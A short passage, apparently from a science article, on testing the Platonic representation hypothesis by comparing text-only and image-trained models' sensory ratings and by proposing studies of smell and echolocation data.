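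Xu and colleagues' models are also several generations old, and the Platonic hypothesis concerns what happens as models become more capable. A series of increasingly large text-only models, each paired with an otherwise identical model that also learns from images, would show whether the gap in sensory ratings keeps shrinking. Even if the gap disappeared, the text-only models could have got the missing information from text written by sighted people. Bosch and colleagues therefore suggest studying senses such as smell and echolocation, and data less tied to human surroundings. If a model trained only on echoes came to organise objects as an image model does, that would be much stronger evidence for convergence.
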